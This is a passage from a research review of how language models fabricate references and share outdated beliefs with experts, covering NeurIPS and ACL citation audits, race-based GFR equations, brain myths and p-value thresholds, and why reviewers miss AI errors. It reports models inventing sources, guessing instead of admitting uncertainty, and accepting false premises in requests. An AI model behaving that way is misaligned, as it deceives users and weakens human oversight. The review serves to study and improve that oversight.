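| Place and date | Journal of Mathematical Sciences, 111(3), pages 3713–3719, 2002 | No such article in that issue |

Someone who knows the two authors' work would expect an article like this to exist. The title begins with their usual subject, and "multiscale" suits the citing paper, which uses a two-scale method. The volume and page numbers have the right form, and hardly anyone knows such numbers by heart. Nothing in the reference itself shows that it is fabricated. Shmatko and colleagues can't prove that a model wrote the reference, although their software rated the citing paper as probably a mixture of human and AI text.

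If models choose names by how often they occur in a field, famous researchers should get credit for many papers they didn't write. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) describes a computing education reference with a real title and the correct conference. The listed authors are all prominent in the field, but none of them wrote the paper. In an audit of 111 million references, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) also found that non-existent papers were disproportionately credited to scholars who were already well known.

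### Why models guess

A model could avoid fabrication by admitting that it doesn't know a source. Kalai and colleagues argue that both pretraining and the way developers score models make such admissions less likely.

They first prove that a pretrained model will write false statements even if everything in its training text is true. The proof compares writing true statements with the easier task of recognising them. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true and half are plausible but false. The model serves as the judge, and a statement counts as accepted if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of possible false statements. Then

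$$\text{err} \geq 2\,\text{err}_{\text{judge}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

where err is the share of the model's own statements that are false, $\text{err}_{\text{judge}}$ is the share of the test it misjudges, and $|V|$ is the number of possible true statements. The last term, $\delta$, measures how badly the model's probabilities are calibrated, and it is normally small after pretraining.

If someone's birthday never appears in the training text, the model cannot tell the true date from the 364 false ones, so it misjudges half of the test, and nearly every date it writes will be wrong. A model that always answered "I don't know" would avoid the error, but it would imitate the training text poorly, and pretraining rewards good imitation.

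For facts that follow no pattern, the theory predicts that a pretrained model's error rate will be at least the fraction of those facts that appear only once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. References partly fit this description. A model can infer what an article in a field is likely to be about, but it can't infer who the third coauthor was. It should therefore do better on papers with hundreds of citations than on papers with very few.

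Scoring may encourage fabrication later, when developers tune models and compare them on tests. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right then earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. If wrong answers lost a point, the same guess would average $0.1 - 0.9 = -0.8$ points, and guessing would raise the average score only when the model was more than 50% sure. Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to stop penalising admissions of uncertainty. Their argument about scoring is less secure than the theorem, since they infer the effect from the incentives and don't measure how much fabrication the scoring causes.

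### How often do models fabricate references?

Measured fabrication rates vary widely, partly because researchers have set models different tasks. Walters and Wilder (2023), in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, had two OpenAI models write short literature reviews on 42 topics and checked all 636 citations. Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, asked for reviews of mental health topics, some much better known than others. Xu and colleagues asked for lists of papers in 40 areas of computer science. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* used questions based on guidelines for orthopaedic surgeons.

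In the newest test, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (*Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, 2026) removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked models without web search to supply it. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, 2026) tested the web links cited by models with search. They counted a link as invented if it didn't work and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy. The figures for Linardon and colleagues are from the summary in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026).

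| Test | Models | Share fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Walters and Wilder | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 (2023) | 55% and 18% |
| Linardon and colleagues | GPT-4o (2025) | 6% for depression, 28–29% for less visible disorders |
| Xu and colleagues | 13 models released between December 2024 and September 2025 | 14–95% |
| *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* | The default version of ChatGPT-5 | 7% |
| Topaz and colleagues | Five models released in 2026, without search | 35% |
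| Rao and colleagues | Ten models and research agents with search | 3–13% of links |

The fabrication rate can depend as much on the task as on the model. GPT-5 fabricated 51% of its references in the computer science test, about seven times the rate for ChatGPT-5 on orthopaedics. Web access may explain some of the difference. Xu and colleagues found no consistent benefit from turning on search, but they turned it on through another company's service and warn that the models' own search tools may not have been active.

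Linardon and colleagues' result and the effect of publication date in the computer science test both fit the prediction that models do worse on facts they have seen less often. In that test, models fabricated 28% of the references they dated to 2000 and 99% of those they dated to 2025, a year their training text barely covered, if at all. Reviewers are also likely to know less about an obscure disorder or last month's papers, so fabrications are probably most common where reviewers are least able to recognise them.

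Topaz and colleagues' 35% may overstate the problem in ordinary use, because 50 of the 69 passages were published with a fabricated reference. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate of all 26 models, 10.2%, but it declined to answer 52.1% of the time and fabricated 21.3% of the references it did supply. Only one other model declined more than 3% of the time, so most models still behave as if guessing were better than declining to answer.

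Even references to real papers often included made-up details. When a model named a real paper with a working identifier, the journal was right 97% of the time and the year 96%, but the list of authors only 52%. When the list was wrong, the first author was typically correct and the model had made up the rest. In a few cases, the model gave a real title with the identifier of an unrelated paper, such as a study of fat tissue and the heart with the identifier of an orthodontics article.

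Search makes fabricated citations less common but doesn't eliminate them. In Rao and colleagues' test, agents that write long research reports invented 10.7% of their links, while ordinary models with search invented 4.8%. Google's agent accounted for most of that difference, as OpenAI's invented only 3.5%. Some links counted as invented may have led to real pages that were never archived, and newer models may do better. When three models could test their own links and replace the bad ones, the share of broken links fell from 5–16% to under 1%.

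### Fabrications that passed expert review

Shmatko and colleagues at GPTZero scanned 4,841 of the papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025 and confirmed 100 fabricated references in 53 of them (about 1.1%). At least three reviewers had read each paper. GPTZero has a commercial interest in finding such errors, but the conference's board did not reject the figure in its statement, quoted in Goldman (2026), *NeurIPS, one of the world’s top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*. The board said that incorrect references don't necessarily invalidate a paper's content. Authors may, for example, have described a source they knew and asked a model to format the reference. That could have happened with the article on the Poisson equation.

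Xu and colleagues found similar problems in an independent count of 56,381 papers from eight conferences on AI and computer security, including NeurIPS. In 2025, 1.61% of the papers had at least one reference that was untraceable or seriously wrong. From 2020 to 2024, a period that began before ChatGPT existed, the yearly rate was between 0.76% and 0.98%, with an average of 0.89%. If people kept making such errors at that average rate, their errors would account for more than half of the affected papers in 2025.

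The rise was much steeper in language processing. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, checked 17,842 papers from three conference series in that field. They found non-existent references in 20 papers from 2024 (0.28%) and 275 from 2025 (2.59%). These are minimum figures because the researchers looked mainly at references to papers from the same conferences or from one large preprint site.

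The organisers of ACL, one of these conferences, have since reported that they rejected more than 100 papers over non-existent references after the papers had passed review for the 2026 meeting. Software flagged suspicious references during final checks, and human experts confirmed which ones did not exist. The organisers also said that reviewers had earlier found many non-existent references in submissions that were then rejected, so expert review does catch some of them.

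Once a false reference is in print, other authors may copy it. Sixteen papers in Xu and colleagues' collection cite a real paper under the same wrong title, which probably came from the "cite" button on a website. Models seem less prone to copying. Topaz and colleagues found that for the 50 passages that had contained a published fabrication, models usually made up a different one.

Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, suggests that one of the NeurIPS fabrications came from training text, because an earlier preprint also contains it. But the preprint and the NeurIPS paper share a method and the unusual name "NFL-BA", so they are probably two versions of one work.

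Lawyers have also missed fabricated citations. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York attorney submitted a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up, and the court sanctioned him after the airline's lawyers could not find them. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reports that courts in several jurisdictions have since sanctioned attorneys for similar filings. The courts treated the false citations as failures of professional checking and did not excuse them as the tool's error. Opposing lawyers have a strong reason to look up every case, because a nonexistent one damages the other side, whereas a peer reviewer gains little from finding a false reference.

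### Do experts find them plausible, or not look them up?

Some of the fabricated citations in NeurIPS papers are obvious to anyone who reads them. One lists its authors as John Smith and Jane Doe, another as "Firstname Lastname and Others", and several have preprint numbers ending in "XXXX". The reviewers of those papers can't have read the references carefully, although the conference had told reviewers to flag such errors.

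The convincing ones are harder to explain. Ansari classed 66 of GPTZero's 100 references as wholly invented and 27 as mixtures of real and false details. He concludes that reviewers missed them because each combined several kinds of deception. But every reference on the list had passed review, so we can't tell from the list which features helped. Researchers would need to compare these references with ones that reviewers caught, such as those in the rejected ACL submissions.

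A plausible fabrication probably gets past experts mainly because it gives them no reason to check it. Blanchard and colleagues distinguish between doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it, which studies often treat as one. Nearly all the experiments they review measure reliance, and few measure doubt directly. A reviewer's approval of a fabricated reference therefore doesn't show whether the reviewer considered it and found it convincing or never considered it.

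Most reviewers don't seem to check references thoroughly. In Xu and colleagues' survey, 76.7% of 30 reviewers said they don't, and 80% had never suspected a fabricated one. Among authors, 41.5% said they copy formatted references without checking them. The sample is small, and the true figures may be worse because people tend to exaggerate their diligence in surveys.

It is understandable that reviewers don't check every reference. Xu and colleagues found 603 untraceable references among 2.2 million, in a collection where papers have about 39 each. At that rate, a reviewer would have to look up about 3,600 references to find one that is untraceable, which would take 60 hours at a minute each. Reading attentively is quicker but less reliable. Sakai and colleagues think only someone who works very close to the cited subject is likely to notice a fabrication that way. About two-thirds of the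 affected papers in their study had only one or two suspicious references, usually among dozens of good ones.

Reviewers who look up a fabricated source will usually find the problem, whatever they believed beforehand, so most of these cases are failures to check rather than shared errors in the sense used here. The check has to cover more than the link, however. One NeurIPS reference has a valid preprint number that opens a real paper with a different title and different authors. Xu and colleagues also describe an article that the journal never published and that appears in Google Scholar only because other papers cite it.

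Software can do the first search and leave the doubtful cases to people, as at ACL. Asking a chatbot whether a reference is real cannot replace that search. Xu and colleagues gave 13 models 100 references from their collection, half of them invalid, and the average accuracy was 38%, worse than guessing. Some of these references were probably unusually difficult, but even a model with search could not be relied on to tell which were valid.

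General warnings don't seem to help much either. In one experiment that Blanchard and colleagues review, a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes had no effect on how often medical students followed its advice. In another, descriptions of where a system tends to fail worked better. A reviewer who knows that models often invent the second and later authors in a citation can check those names.

### Real sources that do not support the claim

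A model can also cite a real source for something the source doesn't say. Suppose a chatbot tells the teacher from the first example that matching lessons to learning styles improves results, and cites a real review that found no such benefit. He searches for the title and finds a real review about learning styles. Unless he reads it, the search only makes him more confident. He is less likely to read it because he already believes the claim, so a check that would expose a fabricated source can fail to correct a misconception he shares with the model.

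None of the large counts includes errors like this. Xu and colleagues compared titles, Rao and colleagues tested links, and Topaz and colleagues say that judging whether a paper supports a passage requires expert review. The available measurements of them are old. *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) cites the ALCE benchmark, on which the best systems fully supported only about half of their answers with the sources they cited. Current models may do much better, but this figure suggests that unsupported claims were once more common than invented links are in recent tests.

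Better search could reduce the number of fabricated sources reviewers see, but they might have to read more real ones. When Rao and colleagues let models replace links that didn't work, they measured whether the new links worked, not whether the pages supported the claims. A model could pass that test by choosing any live page on the same subject.

People make citation errors too. Authors often copy citations from other papers without reading the originals, and 17.3% of the AI users in Xu and colleagues' survey said they cite model-suggested papers without reading them. A reviewer who also cites papers without reading them will have trouble catching these errors in a model's work.

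Showing sources can still help. In the experiments that Blanchard and colleagues review, people relied less on wrong answers when these came with sources, probably because sources make checking easier. Explanations without sources made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. In another experiment, however, drawing attention to sources made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of particular false claims.

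### Details with no source to look up

Some details can't be looked up because the document is their only source. If a paper reports that a new method scored 84.2%, a reviewer can ask whether the number is reasonable but usually can't find out whether anyone ran the experiment.

Shah (2026), in *Self-confessed Fabrications and Rise of TBDs*, lists 30 papers whose own text describes some of the reported results as placeholders or hypothetical values, often with an instruction to replace them with real measurements. One describes all values in its tables as simulated. Twenty of the papers are submissions to ICLR 2027, another large AI conference, and ten are preprints. Shah stresses that these statements don't show whether AI was involved or whether anyone meant to mislead.

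The authors evidently did not read their own papers closely before submitting them. A reviewer could catch these cases by reading the notes in the captions, but not if the authors had deleted the notes and kept the numbers. Nobody knows how many papers contain invented results without such a note. The searches that found fabricated references can't detect invented results, because there is no index of experiments to check them against.

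A believable number may be enough to convince a checker, as invented statistics did for an evaluator in Wen and colleagues' experiment. That evaluator had a passage to check the statistics against, but when results appear only in the paper itself, a reviewer has to ask the authors for their data and code or repeat the work. Either takes far longer than looking up a cited title.

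## What happens when practitioners hold the same outdated belief as the model?

An outdated professional belief is easy to look up, but the search may confirm it because textbooks and guidelines taught it for years. A reviewer who learned it from them will probably not search.

Kidney medicine has a recent example. Doctors judge kidneys by the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), a measure of how well they filter blood. Measuring it directly requires an infusion, so laboratories usually estimate it from the patient's age, sex and level of creatinine, a waste product in the blood. The standard American equations also used race. *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients* lists the MDRD equation, from 1999, which is

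$$\text{GFR} = 175 \times \text{creatinine}^{-1.154} \times \text{age}^{-0.203} \times 1.212 \text{ (if Black)} \times 0.742 \text{ (if female)}$$

The MDRD equation estimates kidney function and multiplies the result by 1.212 if the patient is Black. For a 50-year-old man with a creatinine level of 2.5 mg/dl, the estimate is about 33 if he is Black and 27 if he is not. Higher figures mean healthier kidneys, so a clinic that refers patients to a specialist below 30 would refer him only if he isn't Black. A later equation, CKD-EPI, raised Black patients' estimates by 15.9%, according to *Systematic review of international studies evaluating MDRD and CKD-EPI*. A task force of two American kidney organisations then recommended removing race and published a new equation, dated 2021, so a doctor or a model that still multiplies by 1.212 is out of date.

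### Why the old view survives

In models, the old view survives mainly because much more text states it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's training text covers 20 years of a field's writing, with the same amount published each year. A correction appears two years before the text ends, and 80% of later writing adopts it. The old view then fills 18.4 of the 20 years' output, or 92%. A model that matches these proportions will produce the old view 92% of the time, unless the prompt points to recent writing. A correction published after the training text ends has no effect until developers train the model further or let it search.

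Human feedback can help a model drop an outdated belief sooner, but only where raters know the belief has been corrected. In *Large language models propagate race-based medicine*, Omiye, Lester and colleagues (2023) found that models did well on some sensitive questions where the misinformation is well known, such as whether race has a genetic basis, and suggested that feedback from raters may be the reason. Raters who had learned the old kidney equation would have had no reason to mark down answers that used it.

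People keep outdated beliefs for different reasons than models do. They may have learned them from a teacher, and *Students’ perceptions on race in medical education and healthcare* describes discredited theories that remain in medical curricula. Daily work seldom corrects these beliefs. A teacher who gives diagrams to his "visual learners" will see many of them learn, but he has no comparison group to show him that similar students learn just as much without diagrams. A doctor usually receives an estimate of kidney function from a laboratory and may not know which equation produced it.

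Knowing more about a subject doesn't always protect people from believing myths about it. Richter and colleagues cite several surveys in which practising teachers who knew more true facts about the brain also believed more myths about it. Some studies of trainee teachers found the opposite. Courses in neuroscience had little or no effect on these beliefs.

Because the causes differ, an outdated belief will rarely disappear from models and from a profession at the same time. A single model release can correct it, while practitioners may need to wait for a new generation of textbooks.

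### Race in medicine

Between May and August 2023, Omiye and colleagues asked ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude nine questions, five times each. Two physicians checked every answer for debunked claims about race, and a third settled disagreements. All four models made such claims at least some of the time. Both OpenAI models sometimes included race when asked how to estimate GFR, even if the question didn't mention it, and gave a false claim about Black people's muscle mass as the reason. On lung capacity, the models mentioned race only when the question did. GPT-4 wrote in one answer that normal values for Black people are 10–15% lower.

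In *Racial bias in pain assessment and treatment recommendations*, Hoffman, Trawalter and colleagues (2016) gave 222 white medical students and residents a list of statements about biological differences between Black and white people, 11 of them false. About half rated at least one false statement as possibly, probably or definitely true. Trainees who believed more of the false statements tended to rate a Black patient's pain lower than a white patient's and made less accurate treatment recommendations.

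Omiye and colleagues took some of their questions from this list, so the two studies overlap on a few beliefs. The trainee column gives the lowest and highest figures among first-, second- and third-year students and residents.

| False belief | Lay adults | Medical trainees | Models in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black people have thicker skin | 58% | 22–42% | All four gave false information |
| Black people have less sensitive nerve endings (models: a different pain threshold) | 20% | 0–14% | Mixed, but GPT-4 was always right |
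| White people have larger brains | 12% | 0–2% | All four were right |

Every model failed on the false belief that trainees held most often, and almost nobody was wrong about brain size. But three beliefs are too few to establish a pattern, and the wording of the questions may explain part of the result. The models were asked to describe "skin thickness differences", which assumes that there are some, while the question about brains was neutral.

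Third-year students and residents were less likely than newer students to believe the false statements. But the study compared different people at each stage of training, and only 28 were residents, so the figures can't show that training removed the beliefs. A quarter of the residents, who already treat patients, still thought that Black people's skin might be thicker.

Deb and Rodman (2024), in *Racial Differences in Pain Assessment and False Beliefs About Race*, repeated Hoffman and colleagues' test on two models in March 2024. They gave each model the age, sex and training year of one trainee at a time and asked it to rate the same statements. Gemini Pro endorsed 24% of the false statements and GPT-4 endorsed 9%, compared with 12% for the trainees. The difference between GPT-4 and the trainees was not statistically significant. The trainees had been tested by 2016, and trainees may have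 changed by the time the models were tested.

The newer evidence mostly concerns other kinds of bias. *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models* describes 36,000 patient cases that OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 wrote for 18 medical conditions. Both models made the patient Black more often than US statistics warrant, by a median of 44% for o3-mini and 31% for DeepSeek-R1. Any one patient might be Black, so a doctor who checked the cases one at a time would have nothing to correct.

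A model might also recommend the new kidney equation when asked about it but still give Black patients higher GFR estimates. *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions* (2026) describes a way to look for this by having three models estimate GFR for 20,000 simulated patients who vary in age, sex, creatinine and race. Abdalla, James and colleagues (2026) give some reason to expect such hidden effects in *The subtleties of abolishing "race correction" in clinical artificial intelligence*, where they warn that removing race from a medical AI system is not enough because historically biased data continue to influence it.

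None of these studies measures how many practising doctors still use the old kidney equation. The closest human comparison is the trainees' beliefs about skin and pain, which are a different mistake.

### Brain myths among teachers

In the survey that provided most of Richter and colleagues' statements, teachers in the UK and the Netherlands accepted 49% of the myths. The three chatbots in Richter and colleagues' experiment did better than the teachers when asked directly, but went along with more than half of the myths when a teacher's request assumed they were true.

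Richter and colleagues also ran a test that helps explain the gap. They took 16 true statements about the brain and wrote requests that assumed the opposite. For example, they asked which tasks suit girls "because of their larger brain size compared to boys", although boys' brains are larger on average. The models went along with the false assumption in 58–70% of these requests, at least as often as they did with the myths. When asked directly about the true statements, they got only 6–17% wrong.

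Few teachers are likely to have written that girls have larger brains, so copying a popular belief doesn't explain these failures. The models seem to accept a request's assumptions whether or not the mistake is common. Mass General Brigham's *Large Language Models Prioritize Helpfulness Over Accuracy in Medical Contexts* similarly reports that models usually complied with illogical medical requests even though they had the knowledge to challenge them.

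How common a mistake is still affects whether a reviewer will catch it. A colleague who read both answers would probably question the answer about girls' brains and approve the one about visual learners. Richter and colleagues did not ask teachers to respond to the same requests, so we don't know how often a human adviser would have challenged the assumptions.

### The 0.05 threshold

Many researchers judge a result by its p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were really no difference. By convention, they call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05. A common mistake is to treat a significant result as proof of an effect and a non-significant one as proof that there is none. In *Artificial intelligence and dichotomania*, McShane, Gal and Duhachek (2025) tested whether models make this mistake too.

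Many experts misinterpret p-values. McShane and colleagues cite a study by Haller and Krauss (2002), who showed people a p-value of 0.01 and six false statements about what it meant. Only 6 of 30 statistics teachers, 4 of 39 academic psychologists who didn't teach statistics, and none of 44 students rejected all six. In earlier experiments by McShane and Gal, researchers in fields from medicine to economics were much less likely to interpret a result correctly when the p-value was above 0.05. Statisticians made the same mistake somewhat less often.

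In August and September 2024, McShane and colleagues gave the questions from those earlier experiments to 12 models, running each version 100 times. In one question, 52% of patients recovered on Drug A and 44% on Drug B, and the model had to say which drug was more likely to help a new patient. Models nearly always chose Drug A when the p-value was 0.049 and very seldom when it was 0.051, according to Kellogg Insight's *When AI Thinks Too Much Like a Human* (2025). Yet if nothing else is known about the drugs, the probability that Drug A is better is

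$$1 - \frac{p}{2}$$

or 97.55% in the first case and 97.45% in the second.

Some models even got a simple comparison wrong. In a second question, cancer patients lived 8.2 months on average in one group and 7.5 months in another, and the models were asked to summarise the results. In the 3,000 trials where the answer options didn't explicitly refer only to the patients in the study, Claude 3 Sonnet answered 1,566 times that the groups were no different, Gemini 1.5 Pro 770 times and GPT-4 Turbo 588 times.

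Researchers and models also both did better when asked to recommend a drug than when asked to predict a recovery. Researchers made the mistake less often, and several models answered the recommendation question well at every p-value. But an explicit reminder that the options referred only to the patients in the study helped the models and made little difference to researchers.

McShane speculates in Kellogg Insight that newer models may do worse because they imitate people better. Two results fit this idea. Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest and oldest Claude model tested, did best of the Claude models on the cancer question, and o3-mini, a reasoning model from early 2025, switched its answers at 0.05 on both drug questions. However, the paper claims only that newer models are not necessarily better. All of these models are now old, and newer ones may no longer make the mistake.

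Researchers have a practical reason to keep the 0.05 significance threshold in mind, because journals are much more likely to publish significant results. A reviewer of a model's summary of a trial with a p-value of 0.051 may therefore expect it to say "no difference" and approve that wording.

### When the reference answers contain the belief

All three cases were discovered because the people who wrote the reference answers did not share the belief. If most researchers in the earlier experiments had written the answers to the drug question, a model that switched at 0.05 would have scored well.

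The effect on measured overlap can be large. In the earlier example, a person and a model each get 20 of 100 questions wrong, 12 of them in common. Suppose 6 of those 12 concern outdated beliefs that whoever wrote the answer key also holds, and all three give the same answer. Both the person and the model would then be scored as correct on those 6.

| | Accurate key | Key with the shared belief |
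|---|---|---|
| Errors by each party | 20 | 14 |
| Joint errors | 12 | 6 |
| Person's accuracy where the model is wrong | 40% | 57% |
| Kappa | 0.50 | 0.34 |

The person looks like a much better check on the model than he is. The key can also lower the model's score when the model improves. If an update leads the model to answer the 6 questions correctly, its true accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, but its score falls from 86% to 80%. A developer who trusted the score might undo the update.

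Checkers can partly address this problem by looking for inconsistent answers, which requires no answer key. Some statisticians might defend the answer that nobody can tell from a single trial which drug is better, but that answer would have to apply at p = 0.049 as well as at p = 0.051. Similarly, checkers can change only a patient's race and compare the kidney function estimates, though someone still has to decide that race should make no difference. Neither method can detect a false belief that a model applies consistently. Detecting one requires reference answers from people outside the shared consensus, such as researchers who study learning styles rather than teachers who use them.

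An answer key written by critics of a belief can have faults too. The models that Richter and colleagues tested consistently agreed that exercises in motor and perceptual coordination "can improve literacy skills", which the key marks as a myth. Since there were 20 myths, this one accounts for about 5 percentage points of the 26–27% error rate. The researchers treat it as a failure by the models, but "can improve" is a weak claim, and a single good trial with a positive result would arguably make it true.

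### Debunked beliefs and live disputes

Agreement between a reviewer and a model is a shared error only if the belief is wrong, not if it is still in dispute. The beliefs about learning styles and skin thickness are wrong on any reasonable reading of the evidence. For example, Omiye and colleagues cite measurements that found similar skin thickness in Black and white women.

The kidney equation is less straightforward. Williams (2023), in *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment*, argues that the old equations led to the same treatment recommendations for Black and non-Black patients with the same directly measured GFR. He also cites a projection that 5.51 million non-Black adults would lose their diagnosis of chronic kidney disease under the new equation. His argument carries limited weight because he is one author dissenting from a recommendation by the two main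 professional bodies, but unlike the belief about skin, it concerns evidence and consequences.

A model that presents the old equation as current American practice is wrong even if Williams's objections are sound. But if a doctor asks whether dropping race was a good decision, a useful answer would give the task force's reasons and the objections, and a reviewer should check that it includes both.

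The 0.05 threshold also mixes a convention with a mistaken belief. A journal editor can reasonably defend the threshold as a convention for deciding what to publish, but not the belief that evidence suddenly appears when a p-value falls from 0.051 to 0.049.

Correction can also go too far. Four of the 15 statements on Hoffman and colleagues' list are true, including that white people are less susceptible to heart disease than Black people. Half of the residents rated that statement untrue. A reviewer who assumed that every reported difference between the groups was a racist myth would reject correct answers, and a model tuned to deny all such differences would make new errors.

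### When the model is more up to date than the reviewer

At least some models did better than practitioners on several of these beliefs, including the brain myths when asked about them directly. In Omiye and colleagues' test, GPT-4 never answered that pain thresholds differ by race. *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths* covers other popular psychology beliefs, such as that handwriting reveals personality and that the polygraph reliably detects lies. Richter and colleagues also cite an experiment in which models had to tell a real neuroscience abstract from a copy with altered results. The models were right 81.4% of the time and experts 63.4%, though this tests knowledge of research findings in general, not of corrections.

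Human review can do harm when the model is right and the reviewer's knowledge is outdated. Suppose a model estimates a Black patient's GFR at 27 using the new equation, which doesn't adjust for race. A doctor who learned the older CKD-EPI equation may think the model forgot the adjustment, multiply by 1.159 and get 31. If the clinic refers patients below 30, the patient misses a referral they should have had. To find out how often this happens, an employer would have to examine the correct answers that reviewers changed as well as the errors they missed.

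### Do current sources fix the problem?

A model with a search tool can in principle find a correction that its training text lacked. But Bard, which could access the internet in 2023, still gave race-based answers about kidneys and lungs. Omiye and colleagues don't report whether it searched before answering. Bard also responded when asked how to "estimate" GFR, a measure of kidney function, but not when asked how to "calculate" it.

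McShane and colleagues came closer to testing what happens when a model is given the right source. They added six principles from a 2016 American Statistical Association statement to the prompt, including one that warns against basing conclusions only on whether a p-value passes a threshold. The models still changed their answers when the p-value crossed 0.05, and adding the principles may have made this worse. The researchers suspect that the repeated mentions of p-values and thresholds led the models to give them more weight.

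Asking for evidence also did little to stop models from going along with brain myths. When Richter and colleagues added an instruction to base the answer on scientific evidence, the share of requests in which the model went along with a myth fell from 65% to 56% for ChatGPT, from 66% to 64% for DeepSeek and from 51% to 36% for Gemini. The instruction to correct unsupported assumptions, described earlier, worked much better. Evidently the models already had much of the relevant knowledge but often didn't apply it without that instruction.

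None of these experiments tested a current model that searched for recent guidance, so they are weak evidence about today's best systems. They do suggest that retrieval should help more with some beliefs than with others. A kidney guideline contains a formula that a model can copy in place of the old one. The statistical principles only warn against a way of thinking, and the model has to work out what to do instead. A model asked for activities for visual learners may not search for evidence about learning styles, and a search for such activities would mostly return pages by people who believe in learning styles.

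Even a successful search helps only if the reviewer accepts the result. A doctor who sees an unfamiliar equation with no explanation may assume the model made a mistake. If the answer includes a note that the equation replaced the older one in 2021 and a link to the task force's recommendation, he can see that the guidance changed after he learned it.

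## Are human-like errors harder to catch than errors no person would make?

A human-like error is one that people commonly make on the same item. For example, a model may use the old kidney equation, and a doctor who learned that equation may approve the answer. An alien error is one that hardly any person would make, such as inventing a reference. Reviewers miss these errors too, and a scientist who would never invent a reference may approve one that a model invented. There are good arguments for expecting either kind to be harder to catch.

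Reviewers usually notice a mistake because it contradicts something they know or looks odd, so they are likely to miss mistakes they would make themselves. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), which discusses AI agents that do research on AI safety, argues that an agent that learns from systematically flawed human judgements will make errors that human review is unlikely to catch. The paper also argues that AI agents will make errors unlike human ones, and that reviewers may struggle to identify these as well. The two claims are compatible because the paper compares AI-generated research with research by people, not human-like errors with unfamiliar ones.

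Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, argue that errors no person would make are the new problem, because people have long experience of catching human ones. Casinos rotate their dealers because people make mistakes when they do the same task for too long. Hospital staff write on a limb before surgery and count the instruments so that none are left inside the patient. Such checks work because human mistakes are fairly predictable. They cluster at the edges of a person's knowledge and increase with fatigue, and someone who is bad at calculus will often admit it. Schneier and Sanders write that a language model might be as likely to get a calculus problem wrong as to propose that cabbages eat goats, and that it sounds equally confident either way. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) similarly warns that AI systems err in patterns that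 people don't detect by reviewing the output.

Models' errors are less random than Schneier and Sanders claim. Models invent more references on obscure subjects than on familiar ones, and they fail more often on questions that people also get wrong. Schneier and Sanders themselves mention some human-like habits, such as giving different answers when a question is reworded, as people do in opinion polls.

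An error that no person would make can also look normal. Any reader will notice a claim that cabbages eat goats, but a made-up article attributed to two real coauthors looks like any other reference.

Schneier and Sanders suggest that developers could train models to make more human-like mistakes by penalising less intelligible ones more heavily. If human-like errors are harder to catch, this training would make human review less effective.

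### Inspecting and recognising

A reviewer catches an error only if he inspects the item and then recognises that something is wrong with it:

$$P(\text{catch}) = P(\text{inspects}) \cdot P(\text{recognises} \mid \text{inspects})$$

Inspecting means doing whatever would reveal the error. Reading the sentence is enough to catch the mistake about goats, but catching an invented reference takes a search. The argument about shared beliefs is about whether people recognize an error, while Schneier and Sanders are mostly concerned with where people look.

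Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reviewer recognises 30% of the human-like errors he inspects and 95% of those no person would make. In a one-page letter, he inspects nearly everything. In a 50-page report, he concentrates on the difficult passages, where a colleague would be most likely to make mistakes. Most of the human-like errors are in those passages, but most of the others are in parts he skims, so he may miss errors he would have recognised on inspection.

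| Document and error | Inspects | Recognises if he inspects | Catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter, human-like | 90% | 30% | 27% |
| Letter, alien | 90% | 95% | 86% |
| Report, human-like | 90% | 30% | 27% |
| Report, alien | 20% | 95% | 19% |

Human-like errors are harder for the checker to catch in the letter, and alien errors are harder in the report, even though he recognises each kind at the same rate in both documents. At these rates, if he inspects 90% of the human-like errors, alien errors are harder to catch when he inspects fewer than about 28% of them.

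Real reviewers may not concentrate on the difficult passages, though. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025) describes two opposing effects of task difficulty on how much people depend on automated aids. People depend on an aid more when a task seems hard, sometimes where they would do better alone. But the aid also makes more errors on hard tasks, and people depend on it less if they can see those errors. Human-like errors are hard to see, so the first effect may well be stronger. If the reviewer of the report deferred to the model on the difficult passages and inspected only 40% of the human-like errors, he would catch 12% of all human-like errors, compared with 19% of alien errors.

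In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 programmers complete Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent produced correct code, code with a defect that the available checks did not reveal, or code with a defect that made the checks fail. Participants readily identified the faulty code when a check failed, but they often missed the hidden defects and still felt highly confident. Some ran only generic checks and never saw evidence of the defect, while others saw the evidence but misinterpreted it.

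Making a model's work easier to inspect doesn't necessarily help people recognise what is wrong with it. In one experiment in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people used a new interface that spelled out what a task required and what an AI agent had assumed. They found errors faster and felt more confident, but the interface had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

### When people have to judge every case

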